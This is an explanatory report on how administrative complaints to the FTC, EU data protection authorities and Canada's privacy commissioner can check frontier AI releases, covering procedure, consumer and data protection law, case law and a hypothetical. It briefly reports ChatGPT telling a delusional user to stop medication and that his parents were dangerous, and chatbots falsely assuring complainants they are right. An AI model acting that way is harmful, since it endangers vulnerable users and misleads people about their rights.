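# Administrative complaints as a check on frontier AI releases

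## What is an administrative complaint?

An administrative complaint is a request to a public authority to investigate a company and use its legal powers. The person who files it describes what the company did and identifies the law they think it broke, but does not sue. The authority then takes charge of the case. Since 2023, individuals and campaign groups have filed such complaints against companies that build AI models, sometimes in the hope of keeping a model off the market. For instance, in its complaint *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US research group, asked for a halt to further commercial releases of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

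Administrative complaints attract people because the laws and agencies already exist, so no legislature has to act. Filing is also cheap. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, for example, charges complainants nothing and tells them they don't need a lawyer.

### Who receives complaints, and who may file them

In the United States, the main federal agency for these complaints is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose primary missions are to protect competition and consumers. The most important provision for AI complaints is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), people can complain by web form, phone call or signed statement. They don't have to show that they are customers or have lost money, but the complaint must involve more than a private dispute because the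 FTC acts only in the public interest.

Each US state also has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue under that state's consumer law. Arizona's office collects consumer complaints through its website. In October 2026 the site also carried *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The attorney general brings that suit, rather than the people who complained.

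In the European Union, a complaint goes to a data protection authority, the independent public body that enforces the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) in its country. The right to complain is narrower here because the complainant has to be a "data subject", meaning a person whose own data the company has processed. A non-profit group may file on that person's behalf, and a member state may let such groups complain without anyone's mandate if they think a data subject's rights have been violated. The complaint has to be about the data, so someone who only believes a model is dangerous cannot complain under this law. They need to find a person whose data the model has used or reproduced, which is seldom hard when developers train on text from the open web. Authorities handle complaints free of charge and can refuse those that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, according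 to the consolidated text of the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigates complaints under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the country's privacy law for businesses. The office received 3,044 of them in 2025–26, more than double the previous year's total, according to Lexpert's *Federal privacy commissioner's annual report notes 109 percent increase in PIPEDA complaints*. The office said one possible reason for the increase is that AI search engines have made its complaint process easier to find.

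### What goes into a complaint

One example is the complaint that noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed on 20 March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, though the answer had his home town and the number of his sons right. The seven-page complaint went to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. Norway applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU.

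noyb's *Complaint* (2025) begins with these facts, including the template reply that Holmen received when he wrote to OpenAI. It then names the law: the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. It closes with what noyb wanted done. Datatilsynet should order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It should restrict the use of Holmen's data while it investigated. noyb also proposed a fine, but put this under the heading of a "suggestion", where the two orders were "requests".

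About two of the seven pages concern whether Norway had the right to handle the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority for cross-border cases. For OpenAI, that points to Ireland. noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office consisted largely of sales staff, decided nothing about the model and probably existed to obtain the "protection by inaction" of the Irish regulator. The argument did not keep the case in Norway. noyb's case log lists Ireland's Data Protection Commission as lead authority by the end of June 2025, and the complaint was still pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing.

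American complaints have the same structure but are longer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, filed a 32-page complaint about OpenAI with the FTC in October 2024. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) does not centre on a single victim. It argues that OpenAI's handling of data and its unreliable outputs were unfair and deceptive under Section 5, and that OpenAI also gave outside developers the means to mislead their own consumers. The ten remedies it requests include a testing programme "both before and during deployment", independent audits, and model deletion, an order to destroy a model built with unlawfully obtained data. EPIC extended this last remedy well beyond data violations, to models that a company deploys with an impermissible risk of errors, bias or other consumer harm.

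Such a list binds nobody. An authority can open an inquiry and pursue none of the remedies on it, or pursue others.

In this report, "complaint" always means a request from outside the agency. In American practice, the word can also mean the document the FTC issues when it brings charges against a company. A chapter on "administrative complaints" in the *Federal Trade Commission Operating Manual* is about those charges.

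### From filing to court

At the FTC, senior officials in the consumer protection bureau can open an investigation without a vote of the commissioners. They can compel a company to provide documents, written answers or testimony by issuing a civil investigative demand, but only if a Commission resolution authorizes it. The company must meet FTC staff within 14 days to discuss how it will comply. It can ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and if it refuses to comply, the FTC can go to federal court. This process is usually not public, and the FTC does not treat the complainant as a party to any proceeding that follows.

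If the evidence gives the Commission "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, it can issue charges. The company can then settle or contest them (FTC, 2025). To settle, it accepts a consent order, which imposes binding duties without an admission of liability. The FTC puts the draft order out for public comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final. If the company contests the charges, an administrative law judge hears the case, and either side can appeal the decision to the full Commission. The company can challenge the Commission's ruling in a federal court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The FTC can also go directly to a district court for an injunction when it believes that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. It can therefore seek an injunction before a model is released.

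The European process involves more authorities. The authority that receives a cross-border complaint passes it to the lead authority, which investigates and circulates a draft decision. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object, and any dispute they cannot settle goes to their joint board. The complainant has a right to hear about progress and the outcome, and can take the competent authority to court if it does not handle the complaint or gives no news for three months. A company can also challenge a binding decision against it in court. When the authorities reject a complaint, the one that first received it issues the rejection, so the complainant can challenge it in the courts of the country where they filed. A further EU regulation will make the test for admitting cross-border complaints the same everywhere (Pingen, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR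 Complaints*). It applies from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

Canada's privacy complaint procedure is gentler. Investigators gather evidence and may show the company their preliminary findings to obtain commitments that resolve the concerns before the case closes. The commissioner has one year to issue a report of findings. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Guide to the PIPEDA complaint process* states that the commissioner cannot impose fines. The commissioner can sign a compliance agreement with the company, which the Federal Court can enforce. Otherwise, the complainant or the Office may, in certain circumstances, apply for a hearing in that court, which can award the complainant damages.

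### What a complaint is not

In a private lawsuit, the injured person goes to court, pays for the case, decides when to settle and can win compensation. The GDPR lets people sue as well as file a complaint, so Holmen could in principle do both. Private individuals cannot sue under Section 5, so anyone who wants to use it against an AI company has to persuade the FTC to act.

Authorities also investigate without a complaint. The FTC's rules list both its own initiative and complaints from the public as origins of an investigation, and the GDPR gives data protection authorities a general task of investigating. An own-initiative inquiry can use the same powers and end in the same orders as one prompted by a complaint. Outsiders can find the two hard to tell apart, particularly at the FTC, where most investigations are confidential. If an inquiry begins some months after a complaint, the timing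 is therefore weak evidence that the complaint caused it. A statement from the authority, or a decision that takes up the complainant's own allegations, would be better evidence.

The FTC uses 6(b) studies, named after a section of the FTC Act, to learn about an industry. It orders companies to provide information, without a specific law enforcement purpose, and may publish part of what it learns. A study does not itself result in an order to change or withdraw a product.

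People can also petition the FTC for a new rule, which would bind every company it covers rather than just one. Petitioners have to do more work than complainants because they must set out the full factual and legal basis for their request, including any facts they know that count against it. Under the FTC's *Procedures for Responding to Petitions for Rulemaking* (2021), a petition that meets the requirements receives a docket number, a public notice, thirty days of public comment and a published decision, none of which the rules on complaints guarantee.

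### The stages of a release

A frontier model is one of "the largest and most powerful" AI systems of its time, in the words of a California Assembly analysis. Neither Section 5 nor the GDPR uses the term, so an authority applying them treats a frontier model like any other product or use of personal data. Release here means making a model, or a product built on it, available to users outside the company that developed it. An authority could step in at four points.

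During training, the company adjusts the model by running large amounts of data through it. There are no customers yet and perhaps no public statements about the model, so consumer law has little to apply to. Data protection law already applies, since the data may include personal information. Under the GDPR, an authority can warn a company that its planned processing is likely to be unlawful, and can ban processing temporarily or permanently.

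The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff use the finished model, for example to write software. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, which makes this the hardest stage to complain about. Some AI-specific safety laws treat internal use separately. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) shows that the August 2025 draft of California's SB 53 had one provision on reports before deployment and another on publishing assessments of internal use.

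At launch, the company makes promises to buyers and the public can first test those promises. An authority that wants to act earlier has to learn of the plan in time, usually because the company has announced it. Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation into Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in March 2024, as noyb noted in the Holmen complaint. OpenAI had already shown Sora but did not release it to the public until that December.

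Everything after that is operation, and both noyb and EPIC filed at this stage. Evidence is plentiful by then because anyone can save a conversation. But the product keeps changing, so an authority can easily spend its time on a model that the company has already replaced. noyb acknowledged that OpenAI had released a new model with web search since Holmen asked his question, which made a repeat of the false story less likely. OpenAI responded, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that the case concerned an earlier version.

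### What counts as a check

Four results could count as checking a release.

1. Preventing it: the model or product never reaches users in the authority's territory.
2. Pausing it: the company launches later than it had planned, or suspends a running service for a time.
3. Changing the product: people can use it, but with different training data, safeguards, age limits or warnings.
4. Penalising the company afterwards: it pays a fine or other financial penalty for what it has already done.

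One case can aim at several of these. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 want both financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The size of a result matters as well as its kind. The restriction that noyb requested would have paused only the use of one man's data, and ChatGPT would have kept running as before for everyone else. OpenAI released the new model with web search before noyb filed, so Holmen's complaint did not cause that change, even if the new model helped him.

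A fifth and weaker result is disclosure, in which the company has to hand over information it would have preferred to keep private. EPIC also asked for compliance reports, incident reports and model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits). Disclosure alone leaves the model on sale. Its value depends on who can read the information, and what a company tells the FTC in a confidential investigation may never reach the people who complained.

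## Which existing laws can an AI model be said to break?

None of the general laws behind these complaints sets a standard that a model must meet before release. Consumer law covers what a company tells its customers and the injuries its products cause them, and data protection law covers information about people. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous therefore has to show that the company misled consumers, injured them or mishandled personal data.

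### Deception under Section 5

Section 5 bans deceptive practices without defining them. The definition in use comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to a committee chairman in Congress, with two commissioners dissenting. For the FTC to find deception:

- there must be a claim, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead;
- it must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances;
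- it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC doesn't have to find anyone whom the claim actually fooled.

Explicit claims are the simplest to work with because their wording shows what was claimed. For an implied claim, the FTC reads the advertisement as a whole and sometimes needs outside evidence of how people understood it. Omissions are harder to use. Leaving out a fact that consumers would have benefited from knowing is deceptive only if the omission makes a claim, or a reasonable expectation, misleading. A company that publishes no safety results and makes no safety claims has probably deceived nobody, unless the product fails at the job it was sold for. The FTC treats every sale as an implied claim that the product is fit for its purpose.

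Who counts as a "reasonable consumer" depends on the audience. The FTC would judge an advertisement for a children's homework helper by its effect on an ordinary child, and a claim aimed at professionals by what those professionals know. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. Small print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline, so a line under the chat window warning that the AI can make mistakes might not be enough to correct a promise of reliable answers.

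Vague statements are safer for the company. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, which probably includes a slogan like "the world's most helpful assistant". "We believe our model is safe" is riskier, because an opinion can be deceptive if the company doesn't honestly hold it, if it misrepresents what the opinion is based on, or if readers reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

Materiality is often the easiest element to prove. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, reasoning that a business wouldn't pay to advertise something its customers didn't care about. It also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. A finding of materiality is also a finding that injury is likely, since consumers who would have chosen differently have lost something.

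### Unfairness under Section 5

The FTC can also act against an unfair practice even when the company has made no misleading claim. Congress restricted this power in 1994. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n) (2018), a practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

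The word "likely" allows the FTC to act before anyone is hurt. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the agency wrote that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. But someone still has to estimate the risk, and for a new model the evidence may be a few test results. It is easier to show that users couldn't avoid the harm, at least from hidden defects, because they can't inspect a model. The comparison with benefits favours a popular product, because the FTC would have to weigh a risk that may never materialise against the use people already get from the model every day.

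EPIC tried to strengthen its case against OpenAI with government policy. Its complaint cites four documents as "established public policies": the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The blueprint and the order both call for testing before a system goes into use, which Section 5 does not require. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence of unfairness but may not make it the primary basis of a finding, so EPIC still needed to show injury to consumers. Policies are also easier to withdraw than statutes. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than three months after EPIC filed.

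### Unfair commercial practices in the EU

The EU's nearest equivalent to Section 5 is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers misleading claims and omissions that are likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have.

Some provisions of consumer law suit safety promises fairly well. A company can break the law by advertising that it follows a code of conduct and then violating a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. It is unclear whether a company's own safety policy would count as such a code. Courts or authorities can also require a company to prove its factual claims, and can treat them as false if the proof is missing or inadequate. Consumer authorities and courts apply these rules, so a complaint about an advertisement usually goes to a different office from a complaint about training data.

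### What the GDPR requires of a model's developer

The GDPR covers almost anything a company does with personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person, and requires a legal basis each time. Consent is one of six possible bases, but a developer that copies text from the open web can't realistically ask everyone mentioned in it. AI companies often rely on "legitimate interest" instead, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), though lawyers have disputed whether they may.

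Developers must also be transparent, which means telling people what they do with their data, even when they got it from somebody else. There is an exemption where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a company that has scraped millions of web pages will want to use it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it accepts the exemption only where a company fully meets its conditions.

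The complaint noyb filed for Holmen relied on the duty to keep personal data accurate. That duty is hard for language models to meet because they generate probable text, which can be false. A false statement about a real person is still personal data. Nobody has settled how accurate a text generator must be or how much a warning to users helps, an issue that also arises in the Canadian findings on ChatGPT and the FTC's 2026 proposed statement on AI accuracy.

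Data protection by design means that a company builds in safeguards from the moment it decides how it will use personal data. For a model, these might be filters that remove names from the training text or block private details in the output. Ireland's Data Protection Commission discusses such measures with companies before launch. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes these discussions as voluntary and separate from complaints and formal inquiries.

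The GDPR's rules on impact assessments are the closest it comes to requiring a safety check before release. A company must write an assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the planned safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite those safeguards, the company must consult the authority before it begins. A missing assessment is unusually easy to prove because the authority can ask for the document.

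### Opinion 28/2024

The Irish authority requested the opinion in September 2024 because the national authorities had no common position on AI models, and the EDPB adopted it that December. The opinion is guidance for those authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it while judging each case on its facts. It covers only models trained with personal data.

Much of the opinion concerns legitimate interest, which a company can rely on only if it passes a three-step test. First, the company's interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. This is rarely an obstacle, as the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example. Second, the use of personal data must be necessary for that interest. A company fails this step if it could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data. Authorities should also look closely at whether it used more data than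 it needed.

The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the interests of the people whose data is used. A lot depends on what those people could reasonably expect, including whether they posted the information publicly, whether they have any relationship with the company, and whether they even know the data is online. A paragraph in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish what they could expect. A company that would otherwise fail the test can improve its position with extra safeguards, such as skipping websites that object to scraping, or waiting between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to opt out.

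Safety is also relevant to the balancing test. The EDPB wrote that authorities may consider whether a company has taken measures against misuse of its model, and mentioned deepfakes, phishing and manipulative AI agents. Complainants can therefore cite weak safeguards against a company that relies on legitimate interest, but the authority decides only whether the company may use personal data, not whether the model is safe enough to release.

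The EDPB also considered whether a finished model still contains personal data. Developers don't usually store the training text in the model, but its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may have "absorbed" some of it. An authority should accept that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data used in training, directly or by questioning the model, is insignificant. The company has to supply the evidence, including tests against known attacks. If the authority finds the company's documents unconvincing, it can conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

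Anonymity matters most when the training was unlawful. Suppose a company trained a model without a legal basis and the model still contains personal data. If the same company runs the model, the authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. If another company deploys it, the authority should ask whether that company appropriately checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found a breach. But if the developer has truly anonymised the model, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation.

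A developer can break data protection law when training a model and still lawfully run the resulting model. A data protection authority can punish the unlawful training, and in some cases it can order the company to erase the dataset or even the model. Any such order has to be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. National law can be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

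### The digital omnibus

These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has applied since July 2026, but the amendments to the GDPR are still only proposed.

The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, and to define personal data more narrowly. National governments objected to both changes. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected the AI article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as closed. On 21 October, however, the Council, which represents the governments, agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of the article, now numbered 88bis. The Council of the EU's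 *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position. The governments kept the existing definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but they added rules on pseudonymised data, where a code replaces the name.

Observers disagree about what the article would do. Cornelißen reads it as confirming current practice: the balancing test would remain, and people could still object to the use of their data. There would also be a limited exception for sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in a training set incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the article would automatically presume that a company's interest prevails, and calls this "digital expropriation". Cornelißen's reading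 seems more natural because the article refers to the existing provision, which contains the balancing test, but the courts would decide. If noyb is right, complainants would lose most of their arguments about the legal basis for training, but they could still complain about transparency and accuracy.

None of this affects a complaint filed now. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament has yet to adopt its own, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after it does. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date for Parliament's position. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

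### A hypothetical: the skipped safety tests

A hypothetical company called Larch sells chatbot subscriptions. Its sales page promises, "We release no model until it has passed our tests for biological and cyber misuse." Larch then releases a new model without running the tests and leaves the promise online. A former engineer tells a campaign group, which complains to the FTC.

A screenshot can easily prove that Larch made the claim. Because the claim is explicit and about safety, the FTC would presume that it is material. Larch could try to rebut this by showing that subscribers cared only about price and quality. It might add that tests for biological misuse protect the public more than the subscriber. That argument has some merit, but Larch weakened it by putting the sentence on its sales page.

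Proving that the claim was false is harder. Larch holds the test records, and without the engineer the group might have had only a suspicion, perhaps because Larch published no results. The FTC could obtain the records with a civil investigative demand, but the group would first have to persuade it to investigate. Larch would then probably argue that the new model was only an update of one that had passed, or that a preview for selected customers is not a release. The FTC would go by how a reasonable subscriber understood the sentence, and only one reasonable reading would have to be false.

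Small changes to the facts would weaken the case. If the page had read "we aim to test our models", the FTC would need evidence that Larch had no intention of testing them. If Larch had removed the promise the day before the release, new subscribers would have seen nothing false, and the case would rest on people who had signed up earlier. If Larch had never made the promise, there would be no deception case, even though the model would be just as untested.

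An unfairness claim doesn't depend on the promise, but it would probably fail. The model has hurt nobody yet, so the FTC would have to show that substantial injury to consumers was likely. The missing tests don't show this, since the model might have passed them. The FTC could easily show that subscribers could hardly have avoided the risk, because they didn't know about it. But Larch would cite the benefits of its product, and the FTC would have little evidence of injury to weigh against them.

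Skipping a test for biological misuse does not in itself breach the GDPR. As with any GDPR complaint, the campaign group would need a person whose data Larch had used, such as someone whose blog was in the training set. It could then argue that Larch had no legal basis for training, failed to inform the blogger or never wrote an impact assessment. The skipped tests would be background, though they might count against Larch in the balancing test.

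The case would be different if Larch had also skipped tests for leaks of training data. An authority would expect to see the results of those tests before accepting that the model was anonymous, and it could rely on their absence in finding against the company.

### What these laws leave out

The largest gap concerns people who are harmed but aren't consumers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never have heard of the company that built it. The unfairness test counts only injury to consumers, and it is uncertain whether the FTC could interpret "consumers" to include these patients. Deception law would help them even less, because they didn't rely on the company's claims or choose its product. The GDPR protects people who aren't customers, but only with regard to their data, so the patients would have little basis for a complaint if the attack used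 none of their data from the model.

Models that a company uses only internally are another gap. As during training, Section 5 has little to apply to, even if the model is more capable than anything on sale. A public statement about how the company handles its internal models could still be deceptive, but only if it was likely to affect what consumers buy. The GDPR still applies, but the EDPB accepts that an authority may reach different conclusions about whether a model is anonymous depending on whether it is open to the public or only to employees, because fewer people can try to extract data from an internal model. Keeping a model in-house can therefore make it easier to show that it is anonymous, which would take its operation outside the GDPR as long as staff put no personal data into it.

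## Does an agency have to act on a complaint?

In the United States, the FTC can ignore a complaint without giving a reason, and the complainant can almost never get a court to intervene. An EU data protection authority has to handle every admissible complaint and report the outcome, and a court can review its decision, but the complainant cannot insist on a particular order or fine. Canada is closer to the EU, since PIPEDA requires the commissioner to investigate unless an exception applies, such as when another procedure suits the complaint better.

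### The FTC's discretion

The Commission decides for itself whether it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law and whether a case would be in the public interest. The FTC Act does not entitle a complainant to an investigation or a reply, and there is no deadline for either.

FTC investigations are normally confidential because news of one can damage a company that has done nothing wrong, and because companies hand over trade secrets that the FTC may not publish. A complainant therefore usually can't tell whether staff are working on the complaint or have dropped it.

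Suing the FTC for failing to act rarely works because of *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision. Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections because the agency had never approved the drugs for that use. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Court ruled unanimously against them. It held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

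The Court reasoned that an agency must consider whether it would win a case and whether the case is the best use of its staff, and that it can judge both questions better than a court can. The Court added that an agency that declines to act is not using its power to coerce anyone. Both arguments apply to AI complaints. A judge would struggle to say whether the FTC should investigate a chatbot before a credit card scam, for example.

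The presumption does not hold if Congress has told the agency when it must enforce. A labour statute, for example, requires the Secretary of Labor to investigate complaints about union elections and to sue on finding probable cause. Section 5 contains no such instruction. The Court also left open what would happen if an agency wrongly believed that it had no jurisdiction, or adopted a policy so extreme that it abandoned its duties. A campaign group could argue the latter if the FTC announced that it would never apply Section 5 to AI models, but silence about one complaint would not be enough.

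EPIC has tried to force the FTC to act. In February 2012 it sued to make the agency enforce a consent order against Google before 1 March, when Google planned to merge the privacy policies of its services. EPIC was in a stronger position than most complainants because Google had already agreed to binding duties. The federal district court in Washington still dismissed the case, holding that the decision to enforce the order belonged to the FTC, and Google made the change on schedule.

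Petitioners for a new rule are in a slightly stronger position. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) confirmed that courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, although they defer heavily to the agency.

### What happens to ordinary people's complaints

Most people who complain to the FTC fill in a web form. Their reports go into Consumer Sentinel, a database the FTC shares with other law enforcement agencies. In 2025 it held about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, which relied on documents from a public records request. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency doesn't respond to each complaint but uses them to target its investigations and warn the public about fraud. She did not say whether the FTC was using any of them to investigate an AI company.

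Many of the complaints are about money. Subscribers ran into usage limits on plans they had understood to be unlimited, or couldn't reach customer service. Others are about privacy. ChatGPT brought up one user's name and school after the user had cleared its memory. Some people objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and wanted it back on the market. One wrote that the loss had made them so ill that their psychiatrist adjusted their medication.

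A few allegations are much more serious. The magazine WIRED made its own records request and received 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT. It reported in October 2025 that seven of them alleged delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. In one, a mother in Utah said her son was having a delusional breakdown and ChatGPT was telling him not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous.

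The FTC doesn't verify complaints before they enter the database, and some would make poor evidence. In the documents FedScoop obtained, several people offer ChatGPT's "admissions" as proof of what OpenAI did with their data, but a chatbot can produce these without access to the company's records. Another person had lost thousands of dollars to a fake hotel-review job on a website with "openai" in its address, a scam that OpenAI apparently didn't run.

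Two hundred complaints are also very few for this database, which received about 6.5 million reports in 2024. If FTC staff look mainly for patterns, they will notice billing problems long before seven reports of delusions. Someone reporting a serious but rare harm probably has a better chance of being noticed through a documented complaint like EPIC's, or through a journalist.

### The right to complain under the GDPR

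Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain to the authority where they live or work, or where they think the breach happened. The authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate", which leaves it some room to decide how much effort a case deserves. Ireland's authority resolves many complaints by explaining the law to one side or reminding the company of its duties.

Article 78 of the GDPR gives complainants the right to go to court, including when they have heard nothing from the authority for three months. But the authority can comply with the three-month rule by writing that the case is still open, so a complainant may receive updates for years without getting a decision. The new EU procedural regulation will add deadlines for the decision itself.

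Article 80 lets non-profit groups such as noyb file complaints and go to court for the people they represent. The groups must have public-interest aims and be active in data protection. The Hellenic DPA, Greece's data protection authority, sets out the same conditions for complainants.

A group that nobody has authorised can still write to a data protection authority (DPA). In February 2025 the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) asked the Hellenic DPA to use its investigative powers over DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had suddenly become popular in Greece. The DPA announced an inquiry on its own initiative. The letter may have prompted it, but the announcement mentions no outside request, and Homo Digitalis had pointed out that the Italian and Irish authorities were already acting.

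In Ireland too, a tip from someone the matter doesn't affect is not a valid complaint, but it can still prompt the Data Protection Commission to act. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes what happened after the broadcaster RTÉ alleged in September 2025 that an unnamed company was selling precise location data from Irish phones. The commission identified the company and got it to suspend its use of Irish users' location data voluntarily before the year ended. This route could suit someone worried about a model that has never used their data, but they can't go to court if the commission ignores them.

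### What the Court of Justice has decided

The EU's highest court explained how far judges can check an authority's work in two joined cases about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency (C-26/22 and C-64/22). Two people had their remaining debts cancelled after insolvency. Germany's public insolvency register deletes that information after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copies for three years. Both complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and sued the authority after it sided with SCHUFA.

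The authority argued that a complaint was like a petition, so a court could check that the authority had looked into it and replied, but not whether the answer was right. The Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023, holding that national courts must be able to review the decision in full, on the facts as well as the law. The authority keeps some discretion over how to remedy a breach, and the national court checks that it has stayed within those limits. On the main dispute, the Court held that SCHUFA could not keep the data longer than the public register did.

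If a European authority decided that OpenAI's warnings about mistakes excused a false story about a real person, that person could ask a judge to consider the question afresh. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, an American whom the FTC had turned away could not get that review.

A second case from Hesse (C-768/21) concerned what an authority must do once it has found a breach. An employee of a savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The customer found out by chance and complained, wanting the authority to fine the bank. The authority took no action against the bank, and the customer sued.

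In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an authority need not impose a fine or other corrective measure for every breach, and that nobody has a personal right to see a company fined. The authority must act where a measure is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. In exceptional cases, it may take no action if the company has already ended the breach and made sure it won't happen again.

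This ruling could help AI developers, who can often change a product within days of a complaint. OpenAI could argue that adding web search to ChatGPT fixed the problem in Holmen's case. But a developer would find it harder to show that the breach won't recur than a bank, which can discipline an employee and restrict access to its files. A language model that has stopped repeating one false story might produce it again when someone phrases the question differently.

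### How a complaint moves between countries

When a complaint moves to a lead authority under the one-stop-shop, the authority that received it remains the complainant's point of contact. In Holmen's case, the Irish authority investigates, while Norway's Datatilsynet passes on messages and takes part in the decision.

A company's lead authority is the one in the EU country where it has its main establishment, which is usually its central administration. If another EU office makes the decisions about personal data and has the power to carry them out, that office counts as the main establishment instead. A Rome court based its judgment in Italy's case against OpenAI on the one-stop-shop rule, which puts the lead authority in charge of cross-border cases. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national authority can act against it separately. In urgent cases, an authority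 that isn't in the lead can also impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months.

Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a large share of complaints goes to the Irish Data Protection Commission. Between May 2018 and the end of 2025, it was lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints, two-thirds of which other authorities had forwarded. It had concluded 79% of the 1,927 by the end of that period. In 2025 it received 315 and concluded 208, so the number waiting grew.

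Most of the complaints the authority concluded that year ended in a settlement between the person and the company. It notified its European counterparts of 163 such settlements. A settlement may be what the complainant wants, for example if the company deletes their data. It does much less for a group that wants to change a model for everyone, because Irish law treats a settled complaint as withdrawn, and the authority doesn't have to decide whether the company broke the law. A campaign group that wants a ruling therefore needs a complainant willing to refuse a reasonable offer.

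The transfer also affects where people can sue. Holmen could challenge a rejection in Norway, but he would probably have to go to court in Dublin if the Irish authority upheld his complaint and ordered less than he asked for, or if it left him without news for three months.

### Complaints written by AI

European authorities now receive many more complaints than two years ago and attribute much of the increase to chatbots that help people write them. In 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission logged 16,160 new cases, including requests for advice, up 45% from 2024. Complaints that went forward for handling rose 27%, to 3,385.

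The increase has continued. The authority's Brussels attaché told a conference in May that contacts in the first months of 2026 were 60% above their 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. He attributed the trend across Europe largely to language models. He is probably right, but their effect is hard to measure because complainants don't have to disclose who or what drafted their text.

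Chatbots can help more people use their rights, including those who would struggle to write a formal letter, but the Irish authority warns that AI-generated complaints are often inaccurate or invalid. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre, which enforces consumer law, reports the same problem and says chatbots often assure people they are in the right when they aren't.

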